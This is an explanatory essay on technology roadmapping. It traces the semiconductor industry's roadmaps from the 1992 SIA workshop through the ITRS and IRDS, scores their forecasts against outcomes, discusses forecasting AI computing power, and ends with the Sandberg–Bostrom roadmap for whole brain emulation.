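# Technology roadmapping from the semiconductor ITRS to AI capability roadmaps

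## How a technology roadmap is built, and how the chip industry built one

A technology roadmap is a dated plan that links goals to the products and technologies they need, and lists the gaps between them. Companies use roadmaps to decide which research to pay for. Whole industries use them so that manufacturers, suppliers and university laboratories prepare for the same thing at the same time. The best-known example comes from the semiconductor industry. American chip makers wrote the first edition in 1992, and from the late 1990s five regions wrote it together as the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Since 2016 the IEEE, the professional body of electrical engineers, has sponsored a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). Planners have also tried the method on technologies that are much harder to plan for, including whole brain emulation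 (copying a particular brain's workings into a computer) and artificial intelligence.

The numbers in most roadmaps are a mix of targets that somebody must meet by a date and forecasts of what somebody expects to happen by then. Roadmaps seldom label which is which, and a reader who mistakes one for the other will misjudge the document.

### Motorola's chart and its forerunners

*Collaborative technology roadmapping* (Phaal, Farrukh and Probert, 2004) calls the usual layout a multi-layered time-based chart. Years run from left to right. The top layer shows markets and customers (why to act), the middle layer shows products (what to offer), and the bottom layer shows technologies (how to make the products). Lines connect the layers. If a product due in year five depends on a component that no laboratory will finish before year eight, the chart shows a three-year gap, and someone must find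 money, find a substitute or reschedule the product.

The electronics firm Motorola worked this way from the 1970s. Its employees Willyard and McClees described the practice in 1987, with a chart for car radios. Phaal (2020), in *Roadmapping for strategy and innovation*, notes that the chart tied technology investment to product strategy ten years ahead. It was part of a larger file, and Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, list the file's eight parts: a description of the business, a technology forecast, the chart itself, quality considerations, the allocation of engineers and money, the patent portfolio, product descriptions with status reports, and a minority report. The minority report is worth copying because workshops are good at producing consensus, even when it is wrong. It showed senior managers promising products and processes that had neither general agreement nor a persuasive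 champion.

Motorola is usually credited with inventing the method, but Kerr and Phaal found older American examples in the archives. In 1963 NASA engineers drew what they called a "coarse roadmap" of space missions, a grid that ran from unmanned flights in Earth orbit to manned operations on the planets. Boeing charted the evolution of scientific instruments for Mars missions in 1967. A 1976 Lockheed study on civil uses of remotely piloted aircraft already had the full set of layers (markets, systems and technologies), about two decades before Philips and a European association of research managers published theirs. A 1978 federal solar heating plan had sections for uncertainties and dissenting views, nine years before Motorola's minority report was published.

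How many of these count as roadmaps depends on how strictly the term is defined. The European association held that time is the prime parameter of a roadmap, and NASA's 1963 grid had no dates. The accompanying text did give some, placing a lunar station in the second half of the 1970s and manned flights to Mars or Venus probably after 1980.

The European association described two ways to build a roadmap. One works backwards from a fixed target to the steps that would reach it, and the other works forwards from today's technologies to what they might make possible. The association advised beginners to work backwards, because people outside the research department find it easier to join a discussion about how to reach a goal than one about what a laboratory technique might be good for.

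### Four workshops at Cambridge

The Institute for Manufacturing (IfM) at the University of Cambridge turned this practice into T-Plan, a short routine for firms that have never made a roadmap. IfM's *Technology roadmapping* describes how 8 to 12 people from across the firm meet in four workshops and produce a first draft of a roadmap for one product or product family.

In the first workshop, on the market, participants list the drivers, which are the outside forces and internal business aims that affect the product. They group these and rank them for each important type of customer. In the product workshop they list possible features and rank them by how strongly each one serves the drivers. In the technology workshop they do the same for technical solutions, ranking them against the features. In each of these three workshops they also write down what nobody in the room knows. In the fourth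 workshop, charting, they put everything on a time axis, link the market, product and technology layers, and agree who will do what.

Each workshop uses a grid to pass its ranking to the next. Suppose a maker of car radios gives "usable without looking" a weight of 5 and "cheap" a weight of 3. A voice control that scores 2 on the first and 0 on the second earns 10 points; a larger knob that scores 1 on both earns 8. The technology workshop then uses the 10 and the 8 as its own weights. The numbers are crude, but an engineer can use them to trace an item of research spending back to a customer, and to see which argument to reopen if the customer changes.

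Errors in a draft made this way can go unnoticed, because the chart shows assumptions about market growth or a rival's plans the same way it shows known facts. According to Kerr and Phaal, Lucent Technologies, the telephone equipment maker, addressed this by drawing a second roadmap that showed only risks and placed each assumption at the date when the firm would learn whether it was true. They add that few other firms have adopted the practice.

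### From one firm to an industry

A manager can order a firm's market and technology people to work together, but no one has that authority over an industry of competing companies. American chip makers came together under pressure from Japanese competitors. *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) reports that by 1985 Japanese companies made 92 percent of the DRAM (the standard working memory of computers) sold in the United States. Paolo Gargini writes as a participant, having worked on technology strategy at Intel and later chaired both the ITRS and the IRDS. In 1987 the US government and 14 companies founded a research consortium, SEMATECH, to which each side contributed $100 million a year.

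The consortium planned its work through roadmap workshops. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), an insiders' history written in the mid-1990s, recounts that about 20 planners from the future member companies began meeting in June 1987. They agreed to aim for a competitive position for US manufacturing by 1990–1993 and picked topics for about 30 detailed workshops, which ran until March 1988. One covered lithography, the step that uses light to print each layer of a chip's pattern onto a wafer (a thin disc of silicon). Its members saw that a goal for 1993 required decisions almost at once, because new printing machines take years to develop. They listed options for printing features of 0.35 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), including X-rays. They did not plan to use the existing light source for features that small, but the industry decided to do so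 in 1994.

The federal government made a second attempt in April 1991, when a presidential advisory committee and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people to North Carolina. They discussed whether the industry could reach a 0.12 µm process and a one-gigabit memory chip by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. The resulting report, *MicroTech 2000*, worked through intermediate steps of 0.35 µm in 1993, 0.25 µm in 1996 and 0.18 µm in 1998. Companies accepted that the acceleration was technically possible but doubted that it would be profitable.

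The advisory committee then asked the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US manufacturers' trade body, to take over. MicroTech 2000 had focused on how to reach one chip by one date. The association's technology committee, under Gordon Moore of Intel, decided instead to start from the current state of the art and set out the needs of five successive generations over 15 years, to 2007.

### The 1992 procedure

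About 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Irving, Texas, for three days in November 1992, by Spencer and Seidel's count; Kerr and Phaal give 178. They worked in 11 groups on subjects such as lithography, interconnect (the wiring between transistors), packaging, and chip design and test. The groups did most of the writing before the meeting. Each circulated a rough draft among its members and revised it, and the organisers sent round a new version with the disputed points marked.

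All 11 groups started from one shared table of overall characteristics. Some of its figures, as Spencer and Seidel reproduce them, are these, with the last column worked out from the cost budget described below:

| Year | Feature size (µm) | DRAM bits per chip | DRAM chip area (mm²) | Wafer processing cost ($/cm²) | Lithography at 35 percent ($/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 Mb | 132 | 4.00 | 1.40 |
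| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 Mb | 200 | 3.90 | 1.37 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 Mb | 320 | 3.80 | 1.33 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 Gb | 500 | 3.70 | 1.30 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 Gb | 700 | 3.60 | 1.26 |
| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 Gb | 1000 | 3.50 | 1.23 |

Each group then derived its own requirements from the table, so none had to guess what the others were assuming. The lithography group could read off how fine a line its machines had to print each year. The interconnect group could work out how many transistors it had to connect and how many wires that would take.

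The roadmap also covered production cost, which Spencer and Seidel say no earlier industry roadmap had treated as a key measure. The organisers set the cost of processing a square centimetre of wafer and divided it up: 35 percent for lithography, 25 for metal layers and etching, 20 for cleaning, 15 for furnaces and implants, and 5 for measurement. Each group therefore had to meet a cost limit as well as its technical targets. If lithography's share stayed at 35 percent, its tools had to print features five times finer in 2007 than in 1992, on the same area of silicon, for 12.5 percent less money.

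The same figures show that the industry expected processing silicon to become hardly any cheaper, so nearly all of the savings had to come from fitting more memory onto each square centimetre. A 16-megabit chip of 1.32 cm² at $4.00 per cm² comes to $5.28, or 33 cents a megabit, before any allowance for defective chips. The 16-gigabit chip planned for 2007 comes to $35, or about a fifth of a cent a megabit, a 150-fold saving.

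Requirements that suit one group can be impossible for another to meet, so the workshop alternated between separate and joint sessions. The lithography group had to talk to the interconnect and materials groups. No single group was responsible for power either. The power a chip uses in switching rises with the number of transistors, their speed and the square of the voltage. The planners wanted more transistors and higher speeds, so they limited power by making lower voltage a requirement for the transistor designers. Groups that still disagreed debated the issues in open session on the last day.

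Participants also concluded from the comparison across groups that the country was investing too little in design, test, packaging and simulation software relative to fabrication. SEMATECH's board started work in those areas in 1993.

In later editions of the ITRS, working groups marked the gaps by colouring each table cell white where manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow where they knew of one, and red where nobody knew of a solution fit for manufacturing. Engineers called a solid block of red cells the "red brick wall". The colours partly clear up the confusion of targets with forecasts, since a number in a red cell can only be a target. Researchers could also use the red cells to find useful problems.

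The last step was to repeat the process and update the roadmap. Spencer and Seidel concede that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written, and they put the cost of maintaining this one at roughly $1 million a year. For the 1994 edition, a single coordinating group replaced three committees, and eight working groups replaced eleven. Almost 300 people met in Boulder, Colorado, for only one day, because the groups had settled their differences in advance. The revision made some entries more specific. The 1992 table had allowed wafers from 200 to 400 mm, but the 1994 edition fixed on 300 mm for the 0.18 and 0.13 µm generations.

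The planners also had to decide how fast the technology would advance over the next 15 years. They assumed that Moore's law would hold and that complexity would quadruple every three years, which means doubling every 18 months rather than the two years usually quoted. Over 15 years that is a 1,024-fold increase, so the memory row of the 1994 table runs from 64 megabits in 1995 to 64 gigabits in 2010. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep this up, but they could not agree on when the slowdown would begin or what curve it would follow. The coordinating group had to give the working groups some number, so it extended the old trend, which made the 2010 figures partly an expectation and partly a default.

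### Five regions, and the last edition

In 1998 trade associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan agreed to write the roadmap together, and the first full ITRS appeared in 1999. New editions followed in odd-numbered years until 2015, with updates between them. The horizon stayed at 15 years, and the planning assumption remained Moore's law. Kerr and Phaal describe two audiences: suppliers, who looked up to six years ahead, and researchers, who looked from six to fifteen. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2007 Edition Executive Summary* (2007) similarly divides its "grand challenges" into one set up to about 2015 and another for 2016 to 2022. By then a standing study group reconciled the work of the different working groups, and the list of contributors filled several pages.

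As the roadmap grew, it became less clear whether it was predicting developments or setting targets. The foreword to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) presents the roadmap as a prediction of the industry's main trends. But according to Kerr and Phaal, the working question was what the industry had to develop to keep Moore's law going, which is a question about targets.

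One example is the transistor's gate insulator, the thin layer that separates the gate from the channel it controls. Each generation of chips had made it thinner, and at that rate it would vanish by 2005. Current would leak through it well before then. Gargini, who led the roadmap, recalls that Moore had been asking since 1991 what the industry planned to do about the problem, and that nobody acted. The ITRS presented it to five regions at once, governments spent heavily on nanotechnology research from 2001, and three remedies reached production: strained silicon in 2003, a new insulator with a metal gate in 2007, and the fin-shaped transistor in 2011. Gargini gives the roadmap much of the credit. But by his own account, university researchers had proposed two of the three remedies long before, and IMEC, a Belgian research centre, proved them workable after SEMATECH declined to build prototypes.

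By 2011 the working groups were describing only part of what made a phone or a data centre better. The committee decided in December 2012 to reorganise, and in the last edition 7 focus teams replaced 17 working groups. The working groups had been divided by manufacturing step, while most of the new teams covered parts of a finished system. Of the teams listed by Semiconductor Digest, three stayed close to the chip and the factory: More Moore (further shrinking of CMOS, the standard type of silicon circuit), Beyond CMOS and Factory Integration. The other four were Outside System Connectivity, System Integration, Heterogeneous Components and Heterogeneous Integration.

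The reorganised roadmap had one edition, the 2015 ITRS. The US association released it in July 2016 and announced that it was the final instalment, as Circuits Assembly's *SIA Releases Final Semiconductor Roadmap* reported. This ended the association's involvement in the exercise, which it had taken charge of in 1992.

### The IRDS

Gargini and others had already found a new host for the roadmap in the IEEE, which launched the IRDS in May 2016. The first full edition came out in 2017. Its 15-year horizon and many of its chapters come from the ITRS. Most of the new material covers levels above the chip, and the IRDS (2020) editors list system integration, data centres, internet communications and quantum computing. The IRDS teams start from the demands of an application such as cloud computing and work down to devices, whereas the older roadmaps started with the transistor and worked up.

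Fewer regions take part than in the ITRS. The committee that Gargini lists for 2023 has two members from Europe, three from Japan and two from the United States. Korea and Taiwan have none, though they held seven of the fifteen seats on the ITRS committee of 2007. Samsung and TSMC, two of the very few companies that still manufacture the most advanced chips, are based there. Partner bodies in Japan and Europe contribute to the work, and government scientists write some of it. *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Metrology* (Obeng, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025), for example, was written by staff of NIST, the US standards institute.

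Full editions now alternate with updates. According to the IRDS (2024) contents page, the 2024 edition has chapters on lithography, More Moore, measurement, factory yield, connectivity, devices beyond CMOS, and systems and architectures. It also has a two-part tutorial on packaging several chips together for high-performance computing and AI, a new study of chip factories' energy use, water use and emissions, and a white paper on autonomous machines that covers robots and embodied AI. The 2025 update covers at least cryogenic electronics and quantum information processing, which Holmes (2025) presented at a workshop in Yokohama that October.

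Gargini, in *IRDS Industry Cooperation Update*, counts 54,101 downloads of the IRDS in 2023, and the IEEE says that chip programmes in Europe, Japan and the United States have drawn on it. But downloads are poor evidence of coordination. The 1992 roadmap mattered because the companies that would buy the chipmaking machines had met with the companies that would build them.

### What made coordination possible

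The chip industry's roadmap relied heavily on agreed physical measures. Feature size and bits per chip meant the same thing to a chemist and an optical engineer, and DRAM makers everywhere were already quadrupling the bits per chip every three years. The measures became less useful as the names of chip generations gradually stopped matching any dimension on the chip. The roadmap's own paper explaining the reorganisation, quoted in Semiconductor Digest, said that the existing method could not capture the whole of the industry's evolution.

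The need for common timing has the strongest support. A printing machine is useless without masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring tools of the same generation, each from a different supplier. SEMATECH's lithography workshop considered them together for every option. Wafer size is an even clearer case, because no toolmaker wants to build for 300 mm wafers while its customers hesitate between 200 mm and 400 mm.

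Even before competition begins, companies will share only some of their research. SEMATECH first planned to develop memory processes jointly, but the plan stalled because, according to Gargini, no company would hand over its secrets. The consortium recovered over about three years by turning to equipment suppliers, whose better machines every member could buy. Although the companies kept their manufacturing processes secret, they were willing to share a list of what they needed from others.

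The host was neutral among American competitors but openly favoured the United States over other countries, since the 1992 workshop was meant to keep the country ahead. This bias was not an obstacle at the start. Phaal summarises a Dutch government study of 78 industry-level roadmaps, in which the successful ones tended to have an existing association, ownership by industry and a sense of urgency, all of which the chip makers had in 1992. The IEEE is more neutral than any trade association but has attracted less participation from leading-edge companies, so neutrality alone cannot be enough.

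The 1992 planners deliberately kept the set of options small by confining the roadmap to mainstream silicon CMOS. Within that boundary they tolerated a good deal of doubt. The 1994 lithography group expected an eventual move away from optical methods but had no preferred replacement. Planners could leave the choice of one technology open as long as everyone agreed on what it had to deliver.

These conditions weakened as the number of leading manufacturers fell, mainly because factories became more expensive. In the 1990s a fully equipped plant cost $600–800 million, which a company with $1 billion in revenue could pay over five or six years. The change to 300 mm wafers, the size the roadmap had standardised, raised the cost well past $2–3 billion in 2002–2003. Companies with $1 billion in revenue stopped building plants and sent their designs to foundries, which manufacture chips for others.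 When the last ITRS appeared, Semiconductor Digest observed that each of the few remaining leaders had a secret roadmap and little motive to compare directions with the rest. This was probably because toolmakers no longer needed a published schedule. A toolmaker with twenty possible customers needs one because it cannot tailor a machine to each, but a toolmaker with three can ask each of them in confidence. A chip maker that publishes its dates in a market that small is mainly informing its two rivals.

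## Scoring the chip roadmaps and using them to forecast computing power

The industry's old tables are public, so anyone can compare them with what happened. A fair comparison takes four steps:

1. Choose one edition and score only its numbers.
2. Write down what each row measures, how, and what its date means.
3. Decide which numbers are targets and which are forecasts before looking up the outcome.
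4. Express each miss in years early or late.

How accurate the roadmap looks depends on which edition is scored, because the numbers changed with every edition. Irei's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* compares eight editions' figures for the area of a DRAM cell, which stores one bit. For 2017, the 2003 edition listed 0.0025 square micrometres (µm²) and the 2011 edition listed 0.0013. The IRDS published in 2017 put that year's cell at 0.00265, the closest figure in the series to an actual outcome. By that measure, the 2003 figure was 6 percent too low, while the 2011 figure was about 50 percent too low even though it was published eight years later.

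Most scores go wrong at the second step, because the name of a chip generation (its node) does not settle which dimension to compare. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) reproduces the 2001 edition's figures for that year. The half-pitch (half the distance from one line to the next) was 130 nanometres (nm) in memory chips and 150 nm in processors. The processors' transistor gates measured 90 nm as printed and 65 nm when finished. Engineers called this whole generation the 130 nm node. The 1992 planners had scheduled 100 nm (0.10 µm) for 2007. Processors reached that size in 1999, eight years early, if the measure is finished gate length. Memory half-pitch was due to reach it in 2003, according to the 2001 edition, which would be four years early.

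The dates in the 1992 table generally refer to the start of production, but Spencer and Seidel note that some entries describe a generation at maturity, which comes later.

For the third step, it helps to ask who was supposed to achieve the number and whether they knew how. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group in 2001, listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the tensions in the exercise, so the contributors knew they were mixing the two.

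### The 1992 table

Irei gives the dates of Intel's manufacturing processes, so the roadmaps can be scored on feature size. The last column shows the time counted back from January of the planned year.

| Planned size (µm) | Planned year | Intel process | Intel's date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1995 | 0.35 µm | March 1995 | on time |
| 0.25 | 1998 | 0.25 µm | January 1998 | on time |
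| 0.18 | 2001 | 0.18 µm | October 1999 | 15 months early |
| 0.12 | 2004 | 0.13 µm | July 2001 | 30 months early |
| 0.10 | 2007 | 90 nm | May 2004 | 32 months early |

The 0.12 µm row counts as early only if a 0.13 µm process is accepted as meeting it. Under a stricter reading, the first process to qualify is the 90 nm one of May 2004, which would make the row on time. Intel was also among the fastest companies, so a score based on the average manufacturer would show a smaller lead over the roadmap. Still, the planners were clearly too cautious about miniaturisation, and a toolmaker who trusted the 2004 date would have been more than two years late for the leading customer.

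The planners greatly overestimated how large chips would become. Of the 1,024-fold growth in memory per chip planned for 2007, finer features accounted for a factor of 25, larger chips for 7.6, and better cell design for the remaining 5.4. Ordinary memory chips in 2007 held one or two gigabits instead of 16, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 8 to 16, or four and a half to six years of growth at the planned pace. Memory cells were dense enough, since at the 2007 ITRS cell size of 0.0277 µm², the cells of a 16-gigabit chip would have covered about 476 mm², less than half of the 1,000 mm² the planners had allowed. But manufacturers did not want to make memory chips that big, because fewer of them fit on a wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect.

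The 1992 table also projected that logic chips would reach 1,250 mm² in 2007. According to Kahng, by 2001 the roadmap had stopped projecting growth and held desktop processors at 140 mm² and server processors at 310 mm².

Other rows are hard to score. The planners called for 10 million logic gates per chip in 2004, and Intel's 90 nm processor of that year had 140 million transistors. At four transistors per gate, that would be 35 million gates, but many of the transistors were used for on-chip memory, so whether the chip matched the roadmap depends on how many. The wafer row gave a range of "200–400 mm", which was so wide that it was almost certain to be right.

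### Clock frequency

The roadmap's largest miss was on clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes each second. The 2001 edition listed 1.7 GHz for 2001 and projected 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. The 2007 edition lowered the 2007 figure to 4.7 GHz, which the 2001 edition had projected for between 2004 and 2005. It also cut growth to about 8 percent a year, which still leads to 9.4 GHz in 2016. Irei, writing after 2017, describes clock rates as often above 3 GHz. If 4 GHz is a fair figure for 2016, the 2001 edition's projection for that year was about seven times too high.

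Heat was the main reason. In 1974 Robert Dennard of IBM and his colleagues had worked out why smaller transistors could run faster without running hotter. If engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor *k*, it switches *k* times faster and uses 1/*k*² of the power. Since *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the heat per square centimetre stays constant.

This works only while the voltage keeps falling. To lower it, designers must also lower the threshold, the voltage at which a transistor turns on. As the threshold drops, the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor rises exponentially. Once the voltage stops falling, the heat per square centimetre grows by *k*² each generation if clock speeds keep rising as before. Since *k* is about 1.4, the heat doubles each generation.

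The 2001 edition contained evidence of the power problem. In the device tables that Kahng reproduces, processor voltage falls from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016, the threshold voltage falls from 0.19 volts to 0.003, and leakage rises a thousandfold. His slides also show that power management would have to improve 25-fold by 2016. The design group had already stopped assuming that frequency would double with each generation, but mainly because half of the past gains had come from splitting the processor's work into shorter steps, which could not get much shorter. The editors did not add a cap on total power to their reasons for slower frequency growth until 2007.

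Defenders of the roadmap can reply that these were targets, and the editions warned that numbers without a known solution might never be met. In 2013 Sebastian Nickel, who was researching the episode, wrote to several people in the industry to ask whether the 2007 revision showed that the problem had not been foreseen or only that the earlier targets had been ambitious. Only Dennard addressed this question. He declined to say whether the old figures had been wishful thinking, and remarked that people who bet against Moore's law had often lost.

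That defence is reasonable for entries like the gate insulator, where the table set out what researchers needed to work on, but it is weak for clock frequency. The design group had calculated that row from a model of transistor speed, and nobody had established that customers needed 28.8 GHz, so it is fairer to score it as a forecast. Targets should also at least be compatible with each other, and these were not unless someone solved the power problem.

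### The predicted end of shrinking

The last ITRS was instead too pessimistic. According to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016), it predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2021 because making them smaller would no longer be economical.

Taken literally, the forecast was wrong, because manufacturers kept making denser chips. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a review of chip trends from late 2025, reports that the 3 nm process TSMC introduced in 2023 made the densest chips about 35 percent denser, and that the company's 2 nm process had since entered volume production. But the gains were small by historical standards. TSMC and Intel both say their newest processes improve on-chip memory density by just under 20 percent. Some of the progress also came without making parts smaller. For example, moving the power wiring to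 the back of the chip saves area without changing any critical dimension.

The roadmaps have kept postponing the expected end of shrinking. The 2015 edition put it in 2021 and the 2022 IRDS put it around 2028, each about six years ahead. In a later edition, the half-pitch is still falling in 2034, and the 8 nm half-pitch has moved from 2028 to 2033. The IRDS attributes the delay partly to better packaging and design, which have made finer lines less urgent. The delay could therefore mean that shrinking has become too hard, or that manufacturers found something cheaper to do first.

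### Did the roadmap cause the trend?

A forecast can come true because people organise their work around it, and Moore's law is the standard example. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that this was deliberate. Intel could keep up with Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed, so Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and created the national and international roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation. In Lécuyer's account, managing the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

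Ethan Mollick, then at MIT, argued in 2006 that Moore's law was accurate partly because it had been revised. Moore had chip complexity doubling every year in his 1965 version and every two years in his 1975 version, and journalists later settled on 18 months. When Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, he found that it doubled every 26 months. He thought the pace had become self-enforcing by then, but he gave much of the credit to foreign competition. A decade before the first industry roadmap, American companies were late with the 64-kilobit memory chip, and Japanese companies delivered it on schedule and took the market.

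A third view is that the trend needed no coordination, because costs fall with experience. Suppose the cost of a component is *c* = *aQ*^(−*b*), where *Q* is the total number ever made and *a* and *b* are constants. If *Q* grows exponentially at rate *g*, then cost falls exponentially at rate *bg*, which looks like Moore's law on a chart. For example, if total output doubles every year and each doubling cuts cost by 30 percent, cost falls by 30 percent a year. Spencer and Seidel report that costs fell at about that rate for nearly three decades up to the mid-1990s, mostly before there was a roadmap.

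The move from three-year to two-year generations is some of the best evidence available that companies did not simply work to the published dates. In the 1994 plan, dimensions shrank to 0.7 of their former size every three years, but according to Kahng they actually did so every two. The 2001 edition had memory chips returning to a three-year cycle, and Kahng adds on a slide, "so we have said before".

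This counts against the idea that companies simply followed the table. It is weaker evidence against Lécuyer's view, because a company that knows its rivals' target date has good reason to beat it. Suppliers' records could help settle the matter. If toolmakers that did not sell to Intel changed their development schedules whenever a new edition brought a date forward, the roadmap was setting the pace, but if they changed them only when a customer asked, it was recording a pace set elsewhere. If the experience view is right, progress should slow in slumps and speed up in booms, whereas a roadmap should keep it steady. The end of the ITRS in 2016 is a weak test, because Intel had already taken about three years to get from 22 nm to 14 nm. Irei remarks that few people have studied the roadmaps' effects.

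The dispute matters for forecasting computing power. If progress depended on coordination, it may slow now that the leading manufacturers keep their plans private. If it depended on volume, demand for AI chips should help sustain it.

### Forecasting AI computing power

A device roadmap covers only part of what an AI forecaster needs. The computing power added each year, in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS), is the number of chips sold times the FLOPS of each chip. The number sold depends on spending and prices. The FLOPS of each chip depend on how many transistors it has and how fast they switch, but also on its design and on the number of bits used for each value. The IRDS is mainly useful for transistor density, voltage and power.

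In practice, forecasters have made little use of the roadmap. *Predicting GPU Performance*, a 2022 paper from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projected the speed of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The researchers fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained 95 percent of the variation in performance. They extended both trends until each reached a limit. Transistors had to be at least 0.7 nm, not much larger than a silicon atom, and each core needed a minimum number of transistors. Across 1,000 simulated runs, progress ended between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOPS per chip.

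The study used only one sentence from the IRDS, the 2022 edition's statement that scaling would saturate around 2028. This was supporting evidence, and the result would be the same without it, because the limits came from physics papers and the dates from the group's own trend lines. The node-name problem also affected the study, because its data recorded the name of each process rather than a measured size. The researchers checked that the names had closely tracked real dimensions in the past, but they may not keep doing so, and a limit based on the width of an atom applies to the real dimension.

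The projection also covered only 32-bit arithmetic and excluded stacked chips and the specialised circuits that AI chips use for numbers with fewer bits. It is therefore of little use for estimating AI computing power as a whole. *Predicting GPU performance*, a forum version of the study, reports that the researchers had wanted to forecast performance per dollar but found prices too hard to estimate.

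An earlier essay, *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (2021), relied more on the IRDS to argue that chips still had room to improve. When its author checked the argument four years later, AI chips had sped up so much for other reasons that the effect of transistor density was undetectable.

Current growth shows how much those other reasons matter. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, writing in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

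If transistor density still doubled every two years, it would contribute a factor of 1.41 a year, leaving 1.77 for everything else. If it rose by 35 percent every three years, which is closer to TSMC's recent record, it would contribute only 1.11 and leave 2.26.

Much of the rest comes from selling more chips. In Epoch AI's *AI chip production* data, sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 551,000 a year later. The dataset counts all of these chips as equally powerful, so none of the nearly tenfold increase in their combined computing power came from better transistors. Google also ships more of its TPU, a chip designed for AI. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the combined computing power of the TPUs shipped through its supplier Broadcom doubled. The number of chips rose by 65 percent, while computing power per chip rose by only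 about 21 percent.

Shorter number formats also raise computing power, in jumps that a table of transistor figures would not show. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's operations per second, but developers need time to adapt their software, and Epoch AI found that new formats took three to four years to spread. Each halving gives a one-time gain, and few bits are left to remove.

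Packaging can matter more than transistors. A March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identified advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processor dies, as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. A forecaster who looked only at a roadmap's logic tables would have missed these bottlenecks.

Higher spending probably accounts for the largest part of the growth in AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 machines, attributes the growth in computing power for training AI models mainly to larger clusters, the biggest of which had over 100,000 chips. According to Epoch AI, the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, while their cost doubled every 13 months, or 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about a third each year, which includes all technical gains, such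 as those from density, formats, design and packaging. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for roughly 70 percent of the growth in performance.

Finance is therefore the first thing to check in a short-range forecast. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. According to a June 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by five large technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If spending on the leading machines stayed level while performance per dollar kept improving at the same rate, their computing power would double about every two and a half years instead of every nine months.

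## Planning for a technology that does not exist: whole brain emulation

Whole brain emulation had no product, customers or prototype when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew up a roadmap for it, whereas the chip industry had planned improvements to a product it already sold. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) grew out of a two-day workshop in May 2007 with 13 named participants, compared with about 200 for the first chip roadmap.

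Sandberg and Bostrom worked backwards from a finished human emulation, listing what it would need and then what each of those things would need. They also adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would check them.

### The goal and the levels of detail

A simulation only has to match what a system does, while an emulation has to produce the same behaviour through the same internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

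Sandberg and Bostrom ranked levels of success. The lowest, which fall short of emulation, are a parts list of the brain's components, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two. A "functional" emulation produces brain-like activity such as slow-wave sleep, and a "species generic" one shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual" emulation resembles the brain it came from more than any other brain. They left aside three further levels, which concern social roles, consciousness and personal identity, because nobody knows how to test for most of what they involve.

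They also listed eleven levels of detail at which someone could model a brain. The table gives their estimate of the computing speed each level needs to model a human brain in real time, and the earliest year they thought $1 million would buy that speed.

| Level | What the model represents | FLOPS | Commodity trend | Supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing | ? | ? | ? |
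| 2 | Connections between brain regions | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4 | Individual neurons that fire (spike) | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | Electrical detail within each neuron | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Plus small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7 | Plus proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 8 | Plus the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
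| 9 | Plus where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2063 |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |
| 11 | Quantum interactions | ? | ? | ? |

Lower rows need more computing power but less understanding, because the mechanics of molecules are much better known than the workings of a brain region. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought levels 4 to 6 would be enough, but that range covers a ten-million-fold difference in computing power, or 45 years on the commodity trend.

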